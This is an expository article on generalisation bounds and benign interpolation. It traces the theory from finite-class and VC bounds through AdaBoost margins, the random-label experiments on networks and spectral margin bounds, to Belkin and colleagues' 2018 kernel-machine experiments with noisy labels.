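# Data-dependent generalisation bounds and harmless interpolation: the 2018 argument of Belkin and colleagues and its reception

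## Generalisation bounds and what they may depend on

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how badly a predictor learned from examples can do on new ones. For decades, the theory behind such guarantees went together with the rule of thumb that a model will predict poorly if it fits noisy training data perfectly. Large neural networks and several much simpler methods break this rule. They fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still predict new data nearly as well as any method could.

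Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, argued that existing bounds could not explain harmless interpolation and that the subject needed new theory. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, proved an impossibility theorem for least-norm interpolation. Interpreting either result requires defining which quantities a bound may depend on.

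### Risk, noise and interpolation

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the subject, starts with the task of telling cats from dogs in photographs, and this section uses the same task. Each photo is a list of pixel values x with a label y, which is −1 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The learner receives n = 10,000 labelled photos drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and new photos come from the same distribution. Suppose also that one label in ten is wrong, at random, in both the training set and the new data.

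The risk of a predictor is its expected error on new data. For this task, that is the probability that its answer differs from the label of a new photo. Someone who recognised every animal perfectly would still disagree with one label in ten, and no predictor can do better. The lowest possible risk, here 0.1, is called the Bayes risk. A predictor with risk 0.12 exceeds it by 0.02, which is its excess risk. In regression, where labels are real numbers and error means squared difference, the Bayes risk is the variance of the noise.

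Computing the risk requires knowing the distribution, but the learner can compute the empirical risk, the share of the training photos on which the predictor disagrees with the label. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. A predictor interpolates if it fits every training label exactly, including the thousand or so that are wrong. Its empirical risk is then zero, so the gap equals the risk. An interpolating predictor with risk 0.12 has a gap of 0.12, although its excess risk is only 0.02. Harmless interpolation, also known as benign overfitting or benign interpolation, is interpolation of noisy data with risk at or near the Bayes risk.

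The puzzle arises when the labels are noisy, because an exact fit then reproduces their errors. With clean labels, one would hope that a good predictor fits the data exactly, and Bartlett and Long point out that researchers have studied that case for decades.

### The bound for a finite class

For a predictor h that someone fixed before collecting the photos, empirical risk is a good estimate of risk. Write R(h) for the risk and R̂(h) for the empirical risk. Each training photo contributes an error of 0 or 1, the errors are independent, and their average has expected value R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, then gives

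P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ = 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), which is about 0.012 for 10,000 photos. This one predictor's gap is therefore below about 0.012 with probability at least 95%.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a learned predictor, because the learner used the training photos to choose it, so its errors on those photos are no longer independent. For example, a lookup table that stores the training photos with their labels and answers "cat" for everything else has zero empirical risk, but its risk is about 0.5 if half of all labels are "dog".

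The standard repair, which Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out in an appendix, is to control every predictor the learner might have picked. Let H be a finite class of |H| predictors, chosen before the data arrive. Give each predictor in H an equal share δ/|H| of the permitted failure probability, so that exp(−2nt²) = δ/|H|. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and here the sum is |H| · δ/|H| = δ. Solving for t gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

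R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( ln(|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

Since this holds for all members of the class at once, it holds for the one the learner chose, however the learner chose it.

For a class of a million predictors the bound is about 0.029. That is not much worse than the 0.012 for a single predictor, because the bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. If the labels were coin flips, every predictor would have risk 0.5, so with 95% probability all million would have an empirical risk of at least 0.47, and none would come close to interpolating. Learning theorists use "capacity" to mean a measure of how many different labellings a class of predictors can fit, so a class of low capacity cannot fit noise.

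The bound also justifies choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, compare that choice with the best predictor in the class and split the difference between their risks into three parts. The chosen predictor's risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most 0.029. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best predictor's, because the learner chose the predictor with the lowest. The best predictor's empirical risk exceeds its risk by at most 0.012, since that predictor does not depend on the sample. So with probability at least 90%, the chosen predictor's risk is within about 0.041 of the lowest in the class. This does not show that the best predictor is good, and a small class may contain no useful predictor.

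A class has uniform convergence when empirical risk and risk are close for all its predictors at once. The derivation above is one-sided because it limits only how far risk can exceed empirical risk. A two-sided version also limits how far empirical risk can exceed risk. The change is small here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the two-sided version with 2|H| in place of |H|, which raises 0.029 to 0.030. In larger classes the difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a predictor has a risk of 0.12 but gets 40% of the training photos wrong. Two-sided uniform convergence then fails, but this doesn't undermine a guarantee of good prediction. For such a guarantee, as Bartlett and Long stress, it is enough that bad predictors rarely look good on the training set.

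A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, also gives a finite class. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) counts the settings in such a class as Q^M, for M weights with Q possible values each. Here that is 2 to the power 32 million. Its logarithm is about 22 million, and the bound comes to about 33. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and random guessing between cats and dogs achieves 0.5, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The learner would need some 44 million photos to bring the bound down to 0.5.

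Counting the functions in a class is a crude measure of its size, and many classes are infinite. The classical replacement is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3. With VC dimension d, the gap is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) note in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that no bound computed from the class alone improves on this by more than a constant factor.

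The VC dimension does not help much for networks because, as Bartlett and colleagues report, it grows at least in proportion to the number of weights in the usual architectures. With a million weights and 10,000 photos, the bound is therefore 10 or more before multiplying by the constant. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) state in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that such a bound drops below 1 only when there are about as many training examples as parameters.

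A more promising approach is to divide the failure probability δ unequally among the predictors. Wilson gives each predictor a weight P(h), fixed before the data arrive, with all weights adding up to at most 1, and allots it the share P(h)δ. The same proof then works with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. Suppose predictors with short descriptions get large weights, say 2 to the power −b for a description of b bits in a suitable code. Then a predictor that fits into 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19 on 10,000 photos, however large the class. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, conclude that one should ask which predictors are likely beforehand instead of counting them. But the learned predictor must have a short description for this to help, and it is not obvious that a network that has copied a thousand random mistakes can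 have one.

### Four kinds of bound

The finite-class bound uses |H|, which is known before anyone takes a photo, whereas the weighted bound uses P(h), which depends on the predictor that training produced. Valle-Pérez and Louis classify bounds by what they assume about the data and the algorithm, and by whether their capacity term depends on the training set. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, classify them by whether they depend on the algorithm and on the distribution. For the argument about interpolation, it is most useful to classify bounds by which quantities the formula may contain.

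| Kind of bound | What its value may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class-only | the class of predictors, n and δ | the finite-class bound, the VC bound |
| Data-dependent | the training inputs and labels, and the learned predictor | Rademacher complexity measured on the training photos |
| Model-dependent | the learned predictor, n and δ | a bound from description length or from the norm of the weights |
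| Distribution-dependent | properties of the true distribution | a bound from the covariance of the inputs |

To calculate Rademacher complexity, we keep the training photos, replace their labels with coin flips, and measure how well the best-matching predictor in the class agrees with the flips, averaged over many rounds of flipping. The score is 0 when even the best match is no better than chance. It is 1 when the class can reproduce any labelling of these particular photos, which makes the bound vacuous. Rademacher complexity improves on the VC dimension by considering only the training photos, because a class may be much less flexible on those than on the worst possible photos.

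Model-dependent bounds are a narrower kind of data-dependent bound. If two training sets of 10,000 photos lead the learner to the same predictor, but one contains many duplicates, a model-dependent bound must have the same value for both, while a data-dependent bound in the wide sense can take the duplicates into account and so differ between them. Distribution-dependent bounds differ from the other three kinds because the learner cannot evaluate them. They can help explain after the fact why a method worked on a known distribution, but someone who has only the photos cannot use them to certify a predictor.

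Each of the later results either rules out one of these kinds of bound or shows that it can still work, and has no bearing on the others. Bartlett and Long's theorem, for instance, concerns model-dependent bounds. The claim that "generalisation bounds fail" for interpolating methods is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies the kind of bound.

Any kind of bound in the table may also use knowledge of the learning algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues give the extreme example of an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same predictor. Someone who knows this can apply Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor and conclude that the empirical risk is an excellent estimate of the risk. Someone who sees only the predictor and the training set cannot rule out that the algorithm searched a huge class to find it. Much recent work tries to use such knowledge. *A Survey on Data-Dependent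 Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) describes a line of research whose bounds cover only the weight settings that the training algorithm visits, because uniform bounds over the full space are vacuous.

The table leaves out one very good guarantee, which comes from testing the trained predictor on a further 10,000 photos kept out of training. The predictor was chosen without using these photos, so its risk exceeds its test error by at most 0.012 with 95% probability, for any distribution and any network. Gastpar and colleagues do not count this as a generalisation bound because it measures the outcome after training and gives little insight into why the algorithm succeeded.

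### Validity is relative to a class of distributions

A bound is valid for a class of distributions if it holds with the stated probability for every distribution in that class. A formula that always returns 0.12 is a valid bound on risk for a class of distributions on which the learner's risk never exceeds 0.12. If the class also includes a distribution whose labels are coin flips, the bound is false. The finite-class bound holds for every distribution, including that one, because it limits only the gap between training error and risk. A bound is tight if it is close to the true risk. The wider the class of distributions, the harder it is for a bound to be both valid and tight, because wherever the formula gives the same value for an easy distribution and a hard one, that value has to be large enough for the hard one.

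Bartlett and Long build this into their definition. Their bound is a function ε(h, n, δ) of the learned predictor, the sample size and the confidence level. It is valid if, for every sample size and every distribution of unit scale, the excess risk is at most ε(h, n, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Unit scale is a mild condition, roughly that the inputs and the label have tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. Their bound limits the excess risk, whereas the finite-class bound limits the gap. For an interpolating predictor on noisy data, the two quantities differ by the Bayes risk.

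Many bounds for interpolating methods are valid only for a class that excludes the interesting case, noisy labels. Bartlett and Long discuss four papers from 2018 to 2020 that prove guarantees for interpolating algorithms. One rules out noise by assumption, and another treats only the noise-free case. In the other two, adding independent noise to the labels makes the bound vacuous or keeps it above a constant. The theorems are correct, but they do not explain how a method can fit mislabelled examples and still generalise.

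### The minimum-norm interpolant and kernel machines

Neural networks are hard to analyse, and most of the exact results concern linear regression, a simpler method that also interpolates. Each example has d features, and the prediction is the weighted sum w·x. An exact fit solves Xw = y, where the n rows of the matrix X are the training inputs and y contains their labels. If there are more features than examples and the rows of X are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors w solve this equation. For example, the weights (−1, 2), (5/3, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) all fit a single example with features (3, 4) and label 5. The minimum-norm interpolant is the predictor with the smallest norm among all those in a class that fit the data exactly. Here it is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

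Any interpolating w is the sum of a linear combination of the training inputs and a vector orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal vector doesn't affect the training predictions and only adds length, so the shortest solution leaves it out. The shortest solution is therefore w = Xᵀα for some vector α of n coefficients, and substituting this into Xw = y gives α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

As Belkin and colleagues note, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the minimum-norm solution when started from zero. This requires no explicit constraint on the norm. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to w, so w never gains a component at right angles to them.

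The matrix XXᵀ contains nothing but the inner products of pairs of training inputs. A kernel machine is what results from replacing those inner products with some other measure of similarity K(x, z), the kernel. Belkin and colleagues use two: the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)), which is smooth, and the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. Both equal 1 for identical photos and fall towards 0 as photos become less alike, at a rate that the width σ sets. The kernel matrix K holds the similarities of all pairs of training photos. The interpolating predictor is

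f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x), with α = K⁻¹y,

and it answers "dog" where f(x) is positive. For these kernels the matrix is invertible whenever the training photos are all distinct, so an exact fit always exists, whatever the labels.

This is still minimum-norm linear regression, but in a larger space. Every positive definite kernel K has a map from photos to vectors such that K(x, z) is the inner product of the vectors for x and z. For the Gaussian kernel, those vectors have infinitely many coordinates, so there are always more features than examples. The functions that are linear in the new coordinates form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, and the length of the weight vector becomes the RKHS norm of the function. For the interpolant, the square of this norm can be computed as αᵀKα, which equals yᵀK⁻¹y.

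A function with a small norm varies slowly between similar photos. If two photos have a similarity of 0.5 and both are labelled 1, the coefficients are both 2/3 and the squared norm is 4/3. If the labels are instead 1 and −1, the coefficients are 2 and −2 and the squared norm is 4. When the similarity rises to 0.9, the squared norm rises to 20 for opposite labels and falls to about 1.05 for equal labels. Labelling mistakes therefore increase the norm, because they put opposite labels on near-identical photos.

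Belkin and colleagues distinguish two degrees of perfect fit for ±1 labels. They call a classifier overfitted if it gets every training label right, which requires only that f(x) have the correct sign on each training photo. They call it interpolated if f(x) equals the label, 1 or −1, on each training photo, to within numerical precision. The formula with K⁻¹y gives an interpolated classifier.

The norm also measures capacity without counting weights. For the class of functions with RKHS norm at most r, Bartlett and colleagues give a complexity penalty of r/√n, up to constants. This penalty does not depend on the number of features, so an infinite-dimensional space does not increase it by itself. Replacing r with the norm of the learned predictor, with a small correction for choosing r after seeing the data, gives a model-dependent bound. With 10,000 photos the penalty is r/100, so, ignoring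 constants, it is below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, only when the norm is under 50.

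## 1995 to 2017: margin bounds and the random-label experiments

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked in a note, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" Bounds that depend only on the function class could not explain this, since they are vacuous for large networks. Belkin recounts that AdaBoost, a method for combining many simple classifiers, raised the same difficulty that decade.

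AdaBoost trains classifiers one after another, often decision trees, and lets them vote. Before each round it shifts weight towards the training examples that the vote so far gets wrong or only narrowly right. A tree with weighted error ε receives a voting weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so better trees count for more. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a benchmark with 26 classes. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds the vote fitted every training example and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds the trees together contained more than two million nodes, and the test error had fallen to 3.1%. Freund and Schapire had earlier predicted, from an analysis based on the size of the class of classifiers, that the test error would eventually rise.

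### The margin of a vote

The empirical risk was zero from the fifth round on, so it cannot account for the later improvement. The strength of the trees' agreement, however, kept changing. With the voting weights scaled to add up to 1, the margin of an example is the weight behind its correct label minus the weight behind the most popular wrong label. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the vote is right. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

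With two labels, −1 and 1, the weighted vote is a number f(x) between −1 and 1, and the margin is y·f(x). Suppose the trees come from a finite class H. Schapire and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote f and every threshold θ > 0 satisfy

P( y·f(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ P̂( y·f(x) ≤ θ ) + O( √( (ln n · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n ) ).

The left-hand side is the risk, counting ties as errors, and P̂ is the share of training examples whose margin is at most θ. The bound depends on the data only through this share, and it does not depend on the number of trees in the vote.

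The proof replaces the large vote f with a small vote g, made by drawing N trees at random, each with probability equal to its voting weight, and giving them equal votes. The average of g over many draws is f, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that their margins on a given example differ by more than θ/2 in a given direction is at most exp(−Nθ²/8). When f is wrong on a new example, g therefore almost always has a margin of at most θ/2. There are at most |H|^N small votes, so the finite-class argument applies with N ln|H| in place of ln|H|, and small margins of g are about as common on new examples as on the training set. On the training set, g rarely has a margin below θ/2 where f has one above θ. A vote with large margins is thus close to a member of a small class, however many trees it contains.

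Suppose there are a million possible trees, 10,000 training photos of cats and dogs, and a vote whose training margins all exceed 0.5. With N = 105 and δ = 0.05, the full expression from the proof gives a bound of about 0.35, which is better than guessing. If the margins only exceed 0.1, the bound is above 1.

Meanwhile, the class of all votes can have unlimited capacity. Schapire and colleagues give an example in which each base classifier answers "dog" for one particular photo and "cat" for everything else, or the reverse, or gives the same answer for every photo. These classifiers cannot label two of four photos "dog" and the other two "cat" in every possible way, so their VC dimension is only 3. Yet a vote of 2n of them can fit any labelling of n distinct photos, and AdaBoost would slowly find such a vote, with zero empirical risk but worthless predictions. Its margins are only 1/n, so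 the margin bound is vacuous, as it should be. A bound that depends only on the class would have to be vacuous for every vote in it, including any good ones.

AdaBoost also tends to produce large margins. If every tree's weighted error is at most ½ − γ for some fixed γ > 0, the share of training examples with a margin below θ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, for any θ smaller than γ.

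The margin bounds were weak as a quantitative theory. Schapire and colleagues reported that their bounds become meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples, and that AdaBoost did far better in practice than the bounds implied. Breiman, and separately Grove and Schuurmans, altered AdaBoost's votes to make the smallest margin as large as possible, and the test error rose more often than not. In one of Breiman's experiments it rose even though every margin had increased, but the data set had 351 examples, too few to contradict the theorem. Schapire and colleagues doubted that any theory could cover every base learner and every source of data and still predict performance accurately, because real problems have structure that general assumptions leave out. According to Belkin, the margin explanation of AdaBoost never won universal acceptance.

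### Networks that fit random labels

Peter Bartlett had proved a related bound for neural networks in the 1990s that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. It does not cover networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and have since become standard. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues reported that test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training set (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, 2026). According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective, researchers in early 2016 were cautiously optimistic that they would find the sense in which trained networks are simple and get useful bounds from it.

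Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope by training each network twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on random labels that had no relation to the images. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The networks were a small version of Inception, with and without batch normalisation (a rescaling step inside the network), a small AlexNet, and two plain networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. The runs below used no explicit regularisation, meaning nothing was added to discourage overfitting.

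| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 0% | 18.00% | 0% | 89.88% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
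| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing among ten classes, which gives an error of 90%. They still fitted the training set almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Networks also fitted images whose pixels the experimenters had scrambled or replaced with Gaussian noise.

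In further runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced each label with a random class with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased. The networks had evidently learned the pattern that remained in the labels and memorised the rest. These runs come closest to harmless interpolation, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the errors with the Bayes risk, so the runs do not show how much harm the memorising did.

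Regularisation made a modest difference by comparison. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced Inception's test error on the true labels from 14.25% to 10.95%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Data augmentation (altered copies of the images), weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units) reduced a bigger Inception network's test error from 40.20% to 22.16%. Guessing would give an error of 99.9%. On random ImageNet labels, the network reached a training error of 4.80% without regularisers and 8.82% with dropout and weight decay. On CIFAR10, only AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

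A short construction shows that even small networks have this flexibility. The n training inputs project to distinct points x₁ < … < xₙ on a suitable line, and thresholds are chosen so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. A ReLU unit with threshold bⱼ outputs max(0, xᵢ − bⱼ), which is zero for points below bⱼ. The matrix of these outputs is therefore triangular with a positive diagonal, so it is invertible, and for any labels, some choice of output weights produces them. The network needs 2n + d weights for inputs with d coordinates. For CIFAR10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest network in the table.

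### What random labels rule out

A bound on the gap that depends only on the class, n and δ has the same value for both Inception runs, which share all three. It must hold for the random labels, where the gap was 0.90, so it cannot be much below 0.90 for the true labels, where the gap was 0.14. Bounds based on the VC dimension are therefore too loose to explain the smaller gap, as are bounds based on the Rademacher complexity of the full class, which does not depend on the training labels and is close to 1 here.

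Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment also rules out an appeal to the smaller, simpler part of the class of weight settings that training can reach. If that part had low capacity, training on random labels would have left a high training error. The same objection applies to uniform stability, which measures how much the loss can change, in the worst case, when one training example is replaced. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

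In a 2021 update of *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues turned the experiment into a general test, under which a measure that has the same value on true and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Bounds that depend on the labels, or on the weights learned from them, may pass. Bartlett and Long stress this limit. In their account, Zhang and colleagues considered a fixed class that includes every function training could produce on some data, however unlikely the data. A bound may instead use a complexity measure that is small for the networks that training on natural data tends to produce.

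Passing the test is not enough, however, as another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They computed minimum-norm interpolants for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. On the raw images, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm was 390 but the error was 0.6%, so the norm alone ranks the two predictors in the wrong order.

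### A margin bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, made the main attempt to apply margin bounds to neural networks after the random-label experiments. A network has one output per class, and the margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the others. Unlike the margin of a vote, this margin has no fixed scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 and changes no prediction. A bound that used the raw margin could therefore be made arbitrarily small, even for a network trained on random labels, and would be false. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also states that the margin bound is not valid without normalisation.

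The remedy is to divide the margin by a measure of how strongly the network can amplify differences between inputs. For layer i, let sᵢ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of its rows. For a ReLU network with L layers the spectral complexity is

C = s₁ · … · s_L · ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

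The product of the sᵢ limits how far the outputs can move when the input moves by one unit. If every input has length at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·C / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the largest layer's width. Multiplying the last layer by 10 now multiplies both C and the margins by 10, and the bound stays the same. The penalty has the same form as the r/√n penalty for kernel machines, with C/γ in the role of the norm.

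The proof again replaces a complicated predictor with one from a finite set. It approximates each layer's output by sampling a few terms from a weighted average, much as Schapire and colleagues sampled trees, and uses the spectral norms to bound how much later layers magnify the error. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks whose product of spectral norms stays below a given limit. This lower bound grows in proportion to the limit but lacks the second factor of C, so it does not match the upper bound.

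The second factor can be very large. A network with three layers of 512 units, whose weight matrices are all the identity, passes non-negative inputs through unchanged, yet each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 512 and C is about 2,660. For 50,000 inputs of length 1, no margin can exceed 1, so the penalty is at least about 12 before constants and logarithms. The general theorem avoids this by measuring each layer's distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance. If that reference is the identity, this network's complexity is zero.

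Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky therefore used their bound to compare networks rather than to certify an error rate. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins at the end of training were similar, but after division by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, so the measure passes Zhang and colleagues' test. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the normalised margins stabilised. The measure correctly ranked MNIST as easier than CIFAR10. It also ranked CIFAR100, which sorts the same kind of images into 100 classes, as about as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels, although learning is possible only on CIFAR100.

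These results left open why training should find networks with large normalised margins. *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019) also criticised such bounds for depending on the training data only through the margin, and its own bound added the sizes of the hidden layers' outputs and of their derivatives. Other researchers derived a similar spectral bound by PAC-Bayes methods, which study randomised predictors. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter found that spectral bounds can grow as the training set gets larger.

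Even a much tighter bound of this kind would need favourable data. For an interpolating network the first term is zero once γ is below the smallest margin, so the penalty alone must be at least as large as the risk. For Inception on the true CIFAR10 labels, any penalty between 0.14 and 0.90 would give a bound that is correct and better than guessing. Belkin concludes that the random-label experiments do not exclude margin bounds for interpolating predictors, provided that the Bayes risk is also small. In that case the best possible predictor fits the training set almost perfectly, and one can safely restrict the analysis to predictors that do the same. With one wrong label in ten, an interpolating network must disagree with the best predictor on about a thousand of the 10,000 cat and dog photos. Bartlett and Long doubt that the spectral complexity of such a network could ever be small. Bartlett,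 Foster and Telgarsky had compared only the original labels with completely random ones, and not the noisy but learnable cases in between.

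## 2018: the argument from noisy labels

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had left out labels that are noisy but still learnable. In 2018 Belkin and colleagues made such labels their central case, and they studied kernel machines instead of deep networks. A kernel machine amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer is fixed during training. Its interpolant has an explicit formula, and the RKHS norm is a natural measure of its complexity, while deep networks have no agreed equivalent of that norm. If kernel machines can interpolate noisy labels and still predict well, then depth is not necessary for doing so. A theory that fails for kernel machines is also unlikely to work for deep networks.

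### Kernel machines trained to zero error

The experiments covered six real data sets. Three contain images (MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers), two contain recorded speech (TIMIT and HINT-S), and 20 Newsgroups contains online posts sorted by topic. For each set, Belkin and colleagues computed the minimum-norm interpolant by solving the linear equations for α. They also trained the same kernel machine with EigenPro, a fast variant of stochastic gradient descent, and recorded the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data.

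Stopping such training early is a common form of regularisation that keeps the predictor from fitting the training labels completely. If interpolation did much harm, one of the early-stopped predictors should have had a clearly lower test error than the interpolant. The table gives test errors in percent, and "best stop" is the lowest of the five recorded values.

| Data set | Gaussian, best stop | Gaussian, interpolant | Laplacian, best stop | Laplacian, interpolant |
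|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR10 (greyscale) | 50.74 | 51.56 | 48.79 | 48.75 |
| SVHN (20,000 examples) | 23.82 | 24.30 | 23.47 | 23.54 |
| TIMIT (50,000 examples) | 36.56 | 36.61 | 36.50 | 36.51 |
| HINT-S (20,000 examples) | 13.10 | 13.67 | 12.67 | 12.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 36.15 | 38.75 | 34.20 | 33.95 |

Choosing the stopping point by its test error favours early stopping, since nobody could do this in practice. Even so, early stopping helped by more than one percentage point only for the Gaussian kernel on 20 Newsgroups. With the Laplacian kernel, the interpolant was never more than 0.07 points worse. Squared error on the test data followed the same pattern. The largest proportional difference was for the Gaussian kernel on 20 Newsgroups, where the error was 0.96 for the interpolant and 0.69 with early stopping.

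Belkin and colleagues concluded that implicit regularisation, in the sense of a training procedure that gives up some accuracy on the training set, could not be the explanation, because an interpolant fits the training set exactly. The remaining explanation is an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the training set equally well. For kernel machines, this bias favours the function with the smallest norm.

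These results do not yet establish harmless interpolation. A test error of 49% on CIFAR10 mainly shows that a kernel applied to grey pixels is a weak image classifier, and nobody knows the Bayes risk of any of the six sets. A defender of the classical theory could reply that the true labels contain almost no noise. If so, an exact fit would be unsurprising, and classical bounds would be available, for instance when a linear function can separate the classes.

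### Adding a known amount of noise

To meet this objection, Belkin and colleagues added noise themselves. In both the training and test sets, they replaced a random fraction q of the labels with labels drawn uniformly from all k classes. Each new label is correct with probability 1/k, so with two classes, q = 0.2 makes one label in ten wrong, which is the noise level of the cat-and-dog task.

This noise does not change which classifier is best. If class j had probability pⱼ for some input, it now has probability (1 − q)pⱼ + q/k, so the most likely class is still the most likely. The Bayes risk becomes

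q(k − 1)/k + (1 − q)r,

where r is the Bayes risk before the change. For labels that were clean to begin with, this is q/2 with two classes and 0.9q with ten.

Belkin and colleagues used only the Gaussian kernel on two synthetic data sets, whose Bayes risk was known from the start. Each point has 50 coordinates, and only the first depends on the label. In the first set, that coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for one class and 10 for the other, so a threshold at 5 separates the classes almost perfectly. The remaining 49 coordinates are uniform between −1 and 1.

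With clean labels, the kernel classifiers were as accurate as the optimal one. With 1% noise, their test error was about 1%, which Belkin and colleagues call the Bayes level. But their formula gives a Bayes risk of 0.5% when 1% of the labels are randomised, so the classifiers either were optimal or had about twice the optimal error rate, depending on how the experimenters counted the noise. With 10% noise, the classifiers were slightly worse than optimal.

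In the second set, the two classes are only two standard deviations apart, and the best threshold misclassifies 15.9% of points. The interpolant stayed within five percentage points of the Bayes risk, with and without added noise. This is a rather loose sense of "near-optimal", since five points are almost a third of 15.9.

The MNIST results give a closer look at how much harm the memorised noise did. Belkin and colleagues trained on up to 15,000 images and compared the kernel machines with nearest-neighbour rules. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule also interpolates, because it copies the label of the most similar training image, while the 5-nearest-neighbour rule takes a vote among the five most similar images and does not interpolate. With 10% noise, a predictor that misclassifies a share e of cleanly labelled digits has a risk of 0.09 + 0.9e. The last column gives the value of e calculated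 from this formula.

| Method, 15,000 training images | Test error, clean labels | Test error, 10% noise | Implied error on clean labels after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian interpolant | 2.07% | 12.16% | 3.5% |
| Laplacian interpolant | 2.39% | 11.41% | 2.7% |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 21.21% | 13.6% |
| 5-nearest neighbour | 4.32% | 13.06% | 4.5% |

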